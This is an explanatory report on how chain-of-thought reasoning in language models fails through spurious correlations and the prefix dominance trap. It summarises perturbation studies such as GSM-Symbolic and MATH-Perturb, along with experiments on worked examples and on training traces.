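# Spurious correlations and the prefix dominance trap in chain-of-thought reasoning

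## How models write out their reasoning, and two ways it goes wrong

In chain-of-thought reasoning, a language model writes out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought or trace, before it gives an answer. Writing a trace often raises accuracy, but not always. In *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 solved 49.6% of a sample of school word problems when it answered at once and 94.6% when it wrote steps first. On nine-digit addition, writing steps lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy from 95.8% to 37.2%.

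Two faults limit how far a reasoning trace can be trusted. The first occurs when a model has learned a spurious correlation and bases a step on the wording or layout of the text instead of on what the problem requires. The second is the prefix dominance trap, in which a reasoning model that starts from a short, poor opening reaches the right answer much less often than when it starts from scratch, even though such models can sometimes catch their own mistakes. Luo and colleagues named the trap in *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025), after finding that accuracy dropped by nearly 20 points when models had to continue from the first 15% of failed traces.

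### One token at a time

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. If $p$ is the question and $r_1, r_2, \ldots$ are the tokens of the response, the probability of the whole response is

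$$P(r \mid p) = P(r_1 \mid p)\; P(r_2 \mid p, r_1)\; P(r_3 \mid p, r_1, r_2) \cdots$$

The probability of each token depends on the question and on everything already written, so an error in the second line of a trace is part of the input for the third line, just as the question is. Ordinary generation doesn't erase earlier text, so even after the model writes "wait, that is wrong", the mistaken line remains and later tokens still depend on it.

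The choice of token usually involves some chance, so the same question yields different traces on different runs. Researchers therefore sample many responses and report pass@1, the average share of single responses that are correct:

$$\text{pass@1} = \frac{c_1 + c_2 + \cdots + c_N}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of responses, and $c_i$ is 1 if response $i$ has the right answer and 0 otherwise. If 20 of 32 responses to a problem are right, pass@1 is 62.5%. Pass@1 measures only final answers, so a lucky right answer after a muddled trace counts in full.

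A tester can also keep only the first part of a trace, called the prefix, and have the model generate the rest again. Each new remainder is called a continuation. Comparing pass@1 with and without the prefix shows how much the prefix helps or hurts.

The generation loop is the same in every model discussed here, but the training differs. With an ordinary model, a user gets a trace by asking for one ("let's think step by step") or by showing worked examples. A reasoning model, such as OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ-32B from Alibaba's Qwen team, writes a long trace by default, with false starts and checks, before it sets out its solution. Its developers usually train it by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts a problem many times, an automatic check compares each final answer with the known one, and training makes the successful attempts more probable.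 The basic form of the method checks only the final answer, so flawed reasoning that happens to reach the right answer gets the same reward as a sound derivation. Smaller reasoning models are often trained by distillation, in which they learn to imitate traces written by a stronger model.

### When a word picks the method

In an invented example, a model is asked: "Maya and Tom have 15 marbles altogether. Maya has 9. How many does Tom have?" The answer is 6. In school exercises, "altogether" usually appears in the question ("How many do they have altogether?"), where it signals addition. A model that has learned to associate the word with addition writes 15 + 9 = 24.

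The presence of the word is a surface feature, a property of wording or layout that does not affect the correct solution. (The word's meaning does affect it, because it identifies 15 as a total.) The link between the word and addition is a spurious correlation, meaning that it holds in the training data but not because of the problem's logic. If it holds in nine exercises out of ten, a model that relies on it alone will pick the right operation 90% of the time on a test drawn from the same source, and the score will not reveal that the model relies on the word.

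*Reasoning in Transformers* (Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson, 2024) studied 840,000 small logic problems, each a list of facts and if-then rules with a statement to judge true or false. The more rules a problem lists, the likelier it is that some of them prove the statement, so counting rules is a decent way to guess. A classifier trained on one portion of the data scored 98.6% on new problems from that portion and 75.0% on problems generated by a different procedure. Training a model to write the whole proof before the verdict did not eliminate the shortcut, and accuracy still fell from 93.9% to 80.6% across the same change of data. Accuracy stayed above 99.8% only when the model proposed one rule at a time and a separate program kept track of the proof.

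These models were small, and the result does not hold everywhere. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) used search problems on graphs, which are networks of points joined by arrows. Changing how many arrows led into the right and wrong candidates, without changing the proof or the answer, strongly affected a model that answered directly but barely affected one that wrote out its steps. Whether a trace protects against a shortcut therefore has to be tested.

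### The route from question to answer

Bao and colleagues split a solution into the instruction (the task description, any examples and the wording of the question), the written steps and the answer. These are meant to form a causal chain, in which the instruction determines the steps and the steps determine the answer. But a model trained on text may also have learned a direct link from instruction to answer, and then the steps can be an explanation of an answer already determined by the instruction.

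To test whether the reasoning steps and the instruction each affect the answer, researchers change one and hold the other constant. They first corrupt the steps, for instance by swapping digits at random, and check whether the answer changes. Then they keep the steps fixed and alter the instruction, either by rewording it or by adding a hint such as "I think the correct answer is", followed by a wrong one. GPT-3.5's results differed by task. On word problems, corrupted steps cut its accuracy from 74.2% to 1.8%, while the false hint had no effect. On addition, corrupted steps lowered accuracy only slightly, from 78.2% to 76.4%, but the false hint lowered it to 22.8% even though the steps were unchanged.

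Four models on six tasks gave 24 cases:

| Structure | Do the steps affect the answer? | Does the instruction affect it directly? | Interpretation | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal chain | Yes | No | Reasoning | 4 |
| Common cause | No | Yes | Explaining a settled answer | 5 |
| Full connection | Yes | Yes | A mixture | 10 |
| Isolation | No | No | Answer comes straight from the question, or at random | 5 |

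The labels come from a significance test, so a "no" means that no clear effect appeared. The result also depends on how the steps are damaged. In the logic problems, negating statements at the beginning or middle of the steps had little effect, so the tests used negated statements in the last third.

A larger gap for this report is that Bao and colleagues test only the links that end at the answer. A model that writes 15 + 9 = 24 in the marble problem and then answers 24 has followed the ideal chain, because its answer depends on its steps. The spurious correlation is earlier, between the question and the steps, so finding it requires a different test that changes the wording of the problem.

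Reasoning models do better on this measure. In *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) found the causal chain in 63% of cases for reasoning models and 30% for ordinary ones. Training seems to matter more than the length of the trace. QwQ-32B, trained almost entirely by RLVR, and DeepSeek-R1, which combines RLVR with distillation, each showed the chain on five of six tasks. Three purely distilled models showed it on three of six, no better than an ordinary instruction-tuned Qwen model. These numbers are coarse because there were only six tasks per model. The labels also vary between studies. GPT-4 on word problems is labelled a causal chain in the earlier paper and isolation in the later one, which used fewer kinds of intervention.

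### What next-token training rewards

Both faults plausibly come from the way language models first learn. The model predicts each token of a text from the true tokens before it, and training adjusts the model to give the actual next token a higher probability. This is called teacher forcing because the model is always given the correct earlier text.

A model can use anything on the page that improves its prediction. If a plus sign is more likely when the word "altogether" appears, using that link lowers the model's error, whatever the reason for the link. Bao and colleagues point out that distinguishing a spurious correlation from a causal one requires an intervention, because training data alone is not enough.

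The objective also rewards likely continuations of the preceding text, whether or not that text is correct. A written solution that begins by misreading the problem tends to carry the misreading through to the end, so the likely continuation of a wrong opening is also wrong. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes another problem, a mismatch between training and use known as exposure bias. In training the earlier tokens are always correct, but in use the model has to build on its own output, and one mistake can lead to a string of others. RLVR counteracts this to some degree, because it rewards a trace that corrects its own mistake and reaches the right answer.

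A familiar worry is that small errors accumulate. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 200-token response is free of error with probability $0.99^{200}$, or about 13%. This argument assumes that the model has learned to predict the next token well and goes wrong only when it generates text on its own, in which case checking and backtracking could correct the errors. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) argue in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that the problem can be deeper, because on some tasks teacher forcing prevents the model from learning the right prediction at all.

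Their example is a path-star graph, in which several separate paths lead out from one central point. The model gets the links in shuffled order, along with the centre and a goal at the end of one path, and has to write out the path to the goal. Say the paths from the centre S are S–A–B–C and S–D–E–F, and the goal is C. Only A is hard to predict, since choosing it means looking ahead to see where each path ends. Once training reveals A, the model can get B by finding the one link that leads out of A, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after the horse that seemed to do sums but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues. The model soon uses the cheat to predict every token after A, so it must learn the first choice without the guidance that the rest of the path could have given.

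In their experiments, models fitted 200,000 training graphs perfectly but picked a path at random on new graphs of the same shape, so they were correct about 50% of the time with two paths and 20% with five. When the researchers supplied a random first point, the models followed that path to its end almost every time, wherever it led. Because of a shortcut the models had learned in training, the first point determined the rest of the path, and even after a wrong first point, each step followed correctly from the one before.

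Two later papers also report chance-level results: *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) and *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024). Frydenlund found that a model still fails when asked for the first point alone, which removes the shortcut through later tokens. This fits the claim that missing guidance causes the failure, but doesn't explain why the task is so hard without it. Part of the reason is how the graph is written out. When Frydenlund kept the links of each path together and put the question before the graph, ordinary teacher forcing solved the task in every trial.

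Changing the training objective also helps. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained small models on graphs with two paths. Next-token training stayed at 50% accuracy regardless of how much data they added, but training the model to predict one additional token raised accuracy to 100%. On a branching graph designed to make the cheat impossible, models trained on next-token prediction began to learn. Multi-token training still did better in most settings, so its benefit goes beyond blocking the cheat. But it can also fail. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), several multi-token methods failed on some path-star graphs, and only a method that trains the model to predict its own internal states solved all of them.

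It is uncertain how much of this applies to large reasoning models. *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025), a survey, cites evidence that models trained only on next tokens still form internal representations of units larger than a token. The path-star models also had to choose the first point without writing any intermediate steps. Bachmann and Nagarajan say their result does not contradict findings that such steps make hard tasks learnable, and a trace that followed the path back from the goal would supply the steps that were missing. Their argument is best read as a theoretical demonstration that this kind of training can produce the two faults, not as proof that it caused them in a given reasoning model.

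### The benchmarks

Four sets of problems recur in the studies of these faults:

- GSM8K consists of grade-school arithmetic word problems, of much the same kind as the one about marbles.
- MATH consists of competition problems at secondary-school level; many studies use a selection of 500, called MATH-500.
- AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a harder competition. The 2024 and 2025 sets have 30 problems each, so one problem is worth 3.3 points.
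- GPQA Diamond consists of 198 questions in physics, chemistry and biology that call for doctoral-level knowledge.

The frontier models of 2026 score far above the models in most of these studies. In *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models*, QwQ-32B had baseline scores of 79.7% on AIME 2024 and 58.0% on GPQA Diamond, and a distilled 7-billion-parameter model scored 51.4% and 46.9%. An effect measured in such models may be larger or smaller in current ones, and finding out requires rerunning the test.

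## Testing whether the steps follow the wording of the problem

A model that writes 15 + 9 = 24 because the marble problem contains the word "altogether" has gone wrong between the question and its first step. To catch this kind of error, a tester changes the wording of the problem and checks whether the steps change when they should and stay the same when they should not:

1. Pick problems that the model usually solves.
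2. Write a variant of each problem that changes one thing.
3. Before running the model, work out the right answer to the variant and the wrong answer that a suspected shortcut would give.
4. Run the model several times on both versions and compare pass@1.
5. Read the traces that end in wrong answers to see which method the model used.

The third step matters because accuracy can fall for many reasons. If the errors cluster on the number that the shortcut predicts, the shortcut is a much better explanation than general difficulty. Here is the marble problem in four variants:

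| Change | Text | Right answer | Answer from a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Maya and Tom have 15 marbles altogether. Maya has 9. How many does Tom have? | 6 | 24, from adding at "altogether" |
| New names and numbers | Priya and Leo have 23 marbles altogether. Priya has 14. How many does Leo have? | 9 | 6, from remembering the original |
| Irrelevant clause | Maya and Tom have 15 marbles altogether. Maya has 9, and 4 of hers are chipped. How many does Tom have? | 6 | 2 or 10, from using the 4 |
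| Familiar method made wrong | Maya and Tom have 15 marbles altogether. Maya has 9 more than Tom. How many does Tom have? | 3 | 6, from 15 − 9 |
| Sentence structure from a legal inventory | Held jointly by Maya and Tom: 15 marbles, of which 9 are the property of the former. State the holding of the latter. | 6 | No particular number |

Each variant exposes only the shortcuts that fail on it. A model that always subtracts the smaller number from the larger will pass every version that changes only the names and numbers, but it will fail when Maya has 9 more than Tom.

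### New names and numbers

The best-known test of this kind is *GSM-Symbolic*, in which Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers, plus conditions that keep the answers sensible (a number of children has to be whole, for example). They filled each template 50 times to make 50 test sets of 100 questions, and tested 25 models on them. They also made harder versions by adding clauses that affect the answer, and another set by adding a clause that doesn't. The table gives the percentage of right answers for six of the models.

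| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two more relevant clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Llama3-8B (instruction-tuned) | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

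In this table, changing the names and numbers lowered the smaller models' scores by up to about 8 points but barely affected GPT-4o's. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. The researchers report that 21 of the 25 models did better on the original questions than on a typical set of variants, and they suggest that some GSM8K questions had leaked into the training data.

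Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded more broadly that the models imitate steps from their training data and cannot reason logically, which led to a dispute about statistics. They had treated each model's score on the originals as a fixed number and found that, for most models, the 50 variant scores differed significantly from it. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov objected in 2025 that the comparison involves two datasets and needs a two-sample test, under which the differences are not significant. The original score is indeed uncertain, since a model with a true success rate of 87% will score between about 80 and 94 on 100 questions in 19 tests out of 20. Gemma2-9B's 79.1 is just outside that range, and most models had smaller drops.

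The agreement among 21 models is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all answered the same 100 originals. If those questions are slightly easier than their variants, every model will score lower on the variants. The variants do have somewhat larger numbers, with more three-digit answers. Gemma2-9B got 98.9% of the calculations in its written solutions right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. Over a four-step solution, that difference would lower the score by about 2 points, so harder arithmetic explains only part of an 8-point drop.

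Researchers also dispute what the spread between test sets shows. Gemma2-9B's best and worst sets were more than 12 points apart, although the questions differed only in names and numbers. Chance could account for this spread. If a model had a 79% chance of getting each question right, its scores on sets of 100 would have a standard deviation of about 4 points, and the observed figure was 3. Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that chance is the wrong standard. They argue that someone who understands a question will solve it whatever names it uses, so a solver should get nearly all versions of a template right or nearly all of them wrong. Gemma2-9B failed renamed versions of questions whose originals it had solved. It is therefore unreliable, but random slips would produce the same pattern as a learned shortcut.

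A tester can avoid much of this by also running the original questions many times, and by comparing each original with its own variants instead of comparing two averages. It also helps to know which problems a model may have seen. In *MATH-Perturb* (2025), Huang, Guo and colleagues wrote variants of 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, 164 from the training set and 115 from the test set. One set of variants, mostly with changed numbers, can be solved by the original method. MetaMath-13B solved 32.3% of the original training problems but 5.2% of the original test problems, although most of the stronger models did about equally well on both. It solved only 7.3% of the variants of the training problems, losing almost all of its advantage on them, as would happen if it had memorised the solutions. The reasoning model o1-mini scored 94.3% on the originals and 95.0% on the variants.

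### An added clause that changes nothing

In one *GSM-Symbolic* question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. Both traces include this subtraction as a step, with a sentence stating that the smaller kiwis have to be subtracted from Sunday's total.

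These drops are too large to be noise. GPT-4o lost 32 points and o1-preview lost 15 compared with the same questions without the clause. o1-preview had no trouble with the two extra clauses that mattered, so the length of the question does not explain its loss. Another question gives current prices and includes a remark that they were 10% lower last year. o1-preview took 10% off and gave last year's total instead of the current one.

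Worked examples did not reliably help. When the researchers first showed the models eight solved versions of the same question, without the extra clause, some improved a lot and others hardly at all. When the eight examples contained a useless clause that their solutions ignored, Llama3-8B's performance did not change and a Phi-3 model did slightly worse.

School problems rarely include an irrelevant number, so a model trained on them can learn that every number goes into the calculation, which is a spurious correlation. But people can have the same habit, and some of the added clauses are ambiguous. One question asks how much more ten sourdough loaves cost than ten muffins if the buyer plans to give away three of the loaves and two of the muffins. The intended answer is \$60. Both o1-preview and o1-mini left out the donated items and answered \$39. A careful person might do the same, because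 the word "if" seems to make the donation part of the question. Anyone who writes such variants should also have people solve them, and drop those on which people disagree.

### A small change that makes the familiar method wrong

The second set of variants in *MATH-Perturb* changes each problem so that the original solution no longer works. The twelve annotators, all doctoral students, changed as little text as possible and made sure that the answer changed. All 18 models did worse on these variants than on the ones that kept the original method. Accuracy fell from 95.0% to 78.5% for o1-mini, from 91.0% to 78.1% for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and from 62.0% to 39.4% for GPT-4o. Both sets consist of newly written problems, so newness alone cannot explain the difference.

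In one original problem, three of ten people at a round table are picked at random to give a presentation, and the question is how likely they are to be in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to pick three people and 10 ways to pick three neighbours, so the answer is 1/12. In the variant, the three speak in a set order, and the second must be sitting next to both the first and the third. The three must still be neighbours, but the second speaker must also be in the middle, which is true of a third of the orders, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet listed the new conditions correctly, then summed them up as "all three people must be sitting consecutively" and answered 1/12. In 20 further attempts it was right ten times, and three of the ten errors were of this kind.

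A good part of the drop probably comes from the new problems being harder. Annotators were told to write variants that need harder skills, and *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) also notes that these variants are more complex. The marble variant is harder too, since "9 more than Tom" takes two steps where the original took one. To separate the causes, Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong solutions from each of two models, all to problems where the model had solved an easier version. They attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorised methods or assumptions. With only 20 cases per model, the true share for o1-mini could be anywhere from about 20% to 60%.

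They also tried giving the model the original problem and its solution before the variant. For the large commercial models, this corrected between 24% and 40% of the errors, because the solution contained useful mathematics. But the example also turned many right answers into wrong ones, because the models followed it where it no longer applied. For most models, the net gain was under 5 points.

A variant that is easier than the original avoids the objection. Suppose the marble problem reads: "Maya and Tom have 15 marbles each. Maya has 9 with her. How many does Tom have?" The answer is 15, with no calculation needed, and a model that answers 6 has solved the familiar problem instead. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) built 80 puzzles on this principle from ten well-known ones. In one, the rabbits of the Fibonacci puzzle are "permanently infertile", so their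 number never changes. A reasoning model interpreted this as temporarily infertile and worked out the Fibonacci sequence. Another puzzle states that it is not a Tower of Hanoi problem, and a model treated the statement as a typo. The researchers also added unusual conditions to 84 competition problems, 34 of them from AIME.

Several of the tested models can answer either directly or after a long trace, so the two modes can be compared within the same model. The table gives pass@1 in percent.

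| Model | Altered AIME, no long trace | Altered AIME, long trace | Altered puzzles, no long trace | Altered puzzles, long trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 43.4 | 29.6 | 67.7 | 37.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 42.7 | 20.8 | 64.5 | 38.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50.7 | 46.7 | 73.3 | 52.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.2 | 46.1 | 65.9 | 65.6 |

The long trace made the two Qwen models perform much worse. The difficulty of the puzzles can't explain this, because the same model solved the same puzzles more often with less reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash shows no gap on the puzzles, and on the AIME problems the gaps for Gemini and Claude are smaller than the margin of about 7 points reported for each score. So the fault varies between developers' models, and long reasoning doesn't always cause it.

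Jang and colleagues also checked whether the models had misread the question. They used a second model to judge whether the first 15 paragraphs of each trace reflected the altered condition. For Qwen3-32B with a long trace, 96% of the puzzle traces reflected it, but only 38% of those reached the right answer. Without the long trace, 84% reflected it, and 74% of those reached the right answer. Most of the failures therefore occurred in traces that reflected the altered condition.

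To follow the drift through a trace, the researchers converted each paragraph into a list of numbers that represents its content (an embedding) and measured whether it was closer to the solution of the original problem or to that of the altered one:

$$\text{contamination ratio} = \frac{\text{paragraphs closer to the original solution}}{\text{all paragraphs}}$$

Accuracy held up while the ratio stayed below about 40% and fell sharply above that. When reasoning models answered incorrectly, the ratio rose as the trace went on. The measure is rough, since a paragraph that mentions the familiar method to reject it may also count as contaminated.

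Two further experiments narrow down the cause. When the researchers made Qwen3-32B answer after 2,000 tokens, its score on the altered AIME problems rose from 29.6% to 51.5%, but its score on the originals fell from 72.8% to 28.7%. The model needs a long trace to solve the originals, but during a long trace it also reverts from the altered problem to the original. Telling the model that the question contained no errors, or something similar, raised its score on the altered problems to between 36% and 43%. Some of the failures therefore come from the model treating the alteration as a user's mistake, which may be sensible in ordinary use. The test sets are small and heavily filtered. Only 34 of 450 machine-written AIME variants passed the checks, and the 80 puzzles are built on ten ideas, so they are not fully independent tests.

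A similar result comes from games with hidden rules. Jin, Zhang and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025), showed models records of play from chess, poker, dice and blackjack and asked them to work out the rules, some standard and some invented. Most models identified more than 90% of the standard rules. On one invented chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were right 55% to 65% of the time, while the reasoning models were right less than 25% of the time. In one trace, o3 fell back on the usual ranking of poker hands. Comparing these models is less controlled than comparing results within a single model, because the study used a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, about a twentieth the size of DeepSeek-V3.

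### Sentence structure borrowed from another subject

The order of nouns, verbs and adverbs in a sentence can also become a cue. If geography questions in the training data often have the form "Where is Paris located?", a model may associate that form with answers about countries. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) reports an extreme case where a model replied "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a meaningless string with a similar order of parts of speech.

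To test the effect in a controlled experiment, the researchers created the correlation themselves. They took facts from Wikipedia that link two things, such as a city and its country or a book and its author, and gave each kind of fact its own sentence structure. They kept the wording vague ("is generally understood to have a fundamental association with") so that only the structure gave a clue to the subject. After training open OLMo-2 models on about 21,600 such examples, they asked the models for the same facts in the usual structure and in the structure used for another subject.

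The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, completed 94% of the facts in the usual structure and 40% in a borrowed one. When the researchers replaced key words with their opposites but kept the usual structure, the model still gave the original answer 93% of the time. Memory of which names go together can't explain both results, because a model relying on it would have done as well in the borrowed structure. When random words replaced the key words, accuracy was only 13%, so structure alone was seldom enough and the Paris example is not typical.

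Shaib and colleagues then looked for the effect in models as released, using fixed-template instructions from a public training collection. When judging the sentiment of short messages with some words replaced by synonyms, OLMo-2-7B scored 85% on templates classed as familiar and 48% on the others. GPT-4o scored 69% and 36%, while Llama-4-Maverick scored 33% on both. These results are weaker evidence than the controlled experiment. Shaib and colleagues call the GPT-4o and Llama-4 results speculative because they cannot confirm what those models were trained on. Also, a template counted as familiar only if the model had answered correctly with its exact wording, so a model that found some phrasings harder to follow would show much the same gap.

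The study did not cover reasoning models or models trained to write out their steps, so it does not show whether a reasoning trace would protect against this cue. A tester could check this by rewriting the marble problem with the structure of an inventory, a recipe and a film review, having people confirm that each version is clear, and comparing the first line of arithmetic the model writes for each.

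### When the text contains no pattern to find

A tester can also give a model evidence that supports no conclusion and see whether it draws one anyway. Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* with nine models, including GPT-5.2, and about 100 people per task. In one task, the participant reads 39 statements about two communities and chooses a teammate from one of them. The statements describe 18 good deeds and 8 bad ones in the larger community, and 9 good and 4 bad in the smaller, which is the same proportion. People chose the smaller community 46% of the time, the models 15% on average and GPT-5.2 12%. In a similar task with two companies, the figures were 40%, 31% and 43%.

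Mai and colleagues count any clear preference for the larger community as an error, but having more evidence about a community can be a reason to choose it. Someone who starts with no opinion about either community and updates on the statements would put the rate of good deeds at 19/28 (67.9%) for the larger and 10/15 (66.7%) for the smaller, and could reasonably pick the larger every time. One control partly addresses this objection. With 16 good deeds and 8 bad ones in the larger community, the same calculation slightly favours the smaller, yet GPT-5.2 chose it only 31% of the time. When both communities had the same number of statements, GPT-5.2 usually chose the one with the better record. The number of statements seems to have mattered more than their content, although the smaller community's advantage was tiny.

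The third task gives clearer evidence. People and GPT-5.2 rated how strongly two events were connected, from 1 to 7, in stories that suggest a link without establishing one. A rating of 4 meant "uncertain". People averaged 4.34 and GPT-5.2 averaged 6.24. When the researchers added proof of a connection, GPT-5.2 gave 6.98, and when the order of events made one less likely, it gave 2.55. Its ratings distinguished strong evidence from weak, but it rated a suggestive coincidence almost as high as a proven connection.

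Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the error without removing it. The gap between people and models shrank from 31 points to 20 for choosing the smaller community, and from 9 to 6 for the companies. In the third task, the models' average rating went from about 24% above the human average to 11% above it.

### Looking inside the steps

A tester can only guess which problems and phrasings were in a large commercial model's training data. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model from scratch on data they have generated. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) describes an environment for this called DataAlchemy, where test questions can differ from the training data in task, length or format. In an invented example, a model learns to reverse a word and, separately, to move each letter one place along the alphabet. The researcher then asks for both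 operations in a row, for a longer word, or for a familiar operation in a question with an unfamiliar layout. The layout of the trace needs a separate test. Because the researcher knows everything the model has seen, they can tie a failure to a particular kind of novelty. The study found that step-by-step reasoning, which it calls "a brittle mirage", broke down when questions moved beyond the training data.

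How far this carries over to large models is uncertain. They learn from far more varied text, which can contain many combinations absent from a small model's training data, and reinforcement learning rewards them for solutions that work rather than for resembling an example. But on the altered puzzles, large reasoning models returned to a familiar solution even when the correct condition was already in the trace. The small-model results show that training on a narrow set of patterns is enough to cause this kind of failure, but how often it occurs in a large model has to be measured on that model.

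Another approach starts from a wrong token in a trace and looks for its source. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces STIM, a method that scores each token by how often it appears with other parts of the text in the model's training data. STIM distinguishes local, mid-range and long-range sources. In the line 15 + 9 = 24, the plus sign might come from "altogether", some distance back in the question, while 24 follows from the four tokens just before it. Li and colleagues found that local memorisation was often the main cause of errors, accounting for up to 67% of wrong tokens. Models relied more on memorised patterns when problems were complex or unusual. The scores also helped to predict which tokens in a faulty step were wrong.

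The 67% is a maximum, not an average. The method also needs the training data, or a good substitute, which rules it out for most commercial models. A frequent pattern is not always a fault. For example, 24 often follows "15 + 9 =" and is the correct answer. STIM measures how often tokens appear together, which alone cannot prove that the model used the link. If STIM traces the plus sign to "altogether", the tester can check whether the model relied on that word by replacing it with "between them", which keeps the meaning, and seeing whether the model now subtracts.

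## Testing whether the form of the trace changes the answer

Changing the wording of a question shows whether the steps follow the wrong cue. A tester can also leave the question alone and change only how the reasoning looks. For the marble problem, a trace that starts "Okay, let's see" and one that starts "To find Tom's share" should both end in 6, because neither phrase bears on the problem. Three tests check for this:

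- Change the worked examples in the prompt while keeping their layout. This suits anyone who puts examples in prompts, and it works with any model. A developer can make the same changes to traces used as training data.
- Force the trace to begin with a particular word. This is the test to choose when a model seems to reason too little on hard questions or too much on easy ones. The tester has to be able to write the start of the trace, which usually means using an open model.
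- Replace the trace with other text of the same length and make the model answer at once. This shows whether the content of the trace contributes to the answer. It needs the same access.

### Worked examples in the prompt

Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh ran the first of these tests in *Text and Patterns* (2022). They gave PaLM-62B, an ordinary Google model with 62 billion parameters, a few solved examples followed by a new question. They altered one ingredient of the examples at a time: symbols (numbers, dates, names), patterns (equations or a repeated sentence frame) or text (everything else). In one of their four tasks, the model judges whether a sentence about sport is plausible. The steps name the player's sport and then the sport the activity belongs to, and the answer is yes if the two match. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

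| Worked examples | GSM8K | Sports | Dates | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only, no steps | 10.1 | 71.1 | 31.6 | 46.0 |
| Correct steps | 27.4 | 93.7 | 45.2 | 60.6 |
| Placeholders instead of numbers, dates or activities | 25.7 | 92.1 | 37.4 | 61.8 |
| False statements in the same layout | 24.4 | 46.0 | 44.8 | 64.8 |
| Patterns without text | 10.0 | 74.1 | 33.5 | 46.0 |
| Text without patterns | 21.5 | 79.0 | 34.2 | 45.0 |
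| Correct steps in an unusual word order | 23.2 | 68.3 | 30.8 | – |

Errors in the examples did little harm only when they left the method intact. False equations such as 5 + 3 = 7 lowered accuracy on GSM8K by only 3 points, presumably because the model could already add and used the examples as a guide to what kind of text to write. But false statements in the sports examples pushed accuracy below chance. A false statement about a player's sport breaks the rule that connects the steps to the answer, so the examples no longer demonstrate the task.

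The last row is a purer test of form because it keeps every fact and changes only the word order ("With 5 toys, Shawn started"). Scores fell by 4 points on GSM8K and by 25 on sports, where the result was worse than without any steps. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh found that the model copied the word order and wrote "A baseball player Bryce Harper is", which names the sport before the player, so the new order changed what the model had to decide first. A change of form can therefore affect the reasoning itself, even without a spurious correlation.

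PaLM-62B had no training in writing long traces, and reasoning models respond differently to examples. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave five reasoning models questions from AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond. They added to each prompt the most similar problems from a collection of 114,000 solved ones, with long, high-quality traces. All five models did worse than with no examples. One example lowered scores by roughly 6 to 16 points on AIME and 1 to 5 on GPQA Diamond, and three examples lowered them by up to 35 points on AIME and 8 on GPQA Diamond. Six points on AIME is only two problems, but the loss grew with the number of examples.

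In one case, the target problem ruled out choosing a chair if both of its neighbours were also chosen. The example dealt with forbidden pairs, and the model replaced the condition with the simpler rule that no two chosen chairs may be adjacent. A second case is less convincing because the line the model copied was true. The model took the number 18 from an example that split the digits 1 to 8 into two groups, and concluded that the digits in odd positions of its own number add up to 18, as do those in even positions. Wang and colleagues call this a misapplied shortcut, but both sums must be 18 if an eight-digit number uses each of those digits once and is divisible by 11.

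These examples differ from the target in both content and wording, so the experiment can't show how much of the loss comes from form. A tester could measure this by comparing each example with a second version that uses the same method in different words. It is also useful to test whether the example harms the trace, the final answer, or both. Wang and colleagues let the model write its trace with the example in view, then removed the example before the model answered. Accuracy improved but stayed below the score without examples, which suggests that the example had affected both the trace and the final answer.

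### Traces as training data

A developer who trains a model on another model's traces needs to know which properties of the traces the new model learns. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 correct traces from a preview version of QwQ-32B, then repeated the training with altered versions of the traces. The table gives each model's average score on four competition mathematics benchmarks, including MATH-500 and AIME 2024.

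| Training traces | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (the model before training) | 56.7 |
| Correct traces | 66.3 |
| Traces that reach a wrong answer | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| All sentences with words such as "wait" removed | 63.0 |
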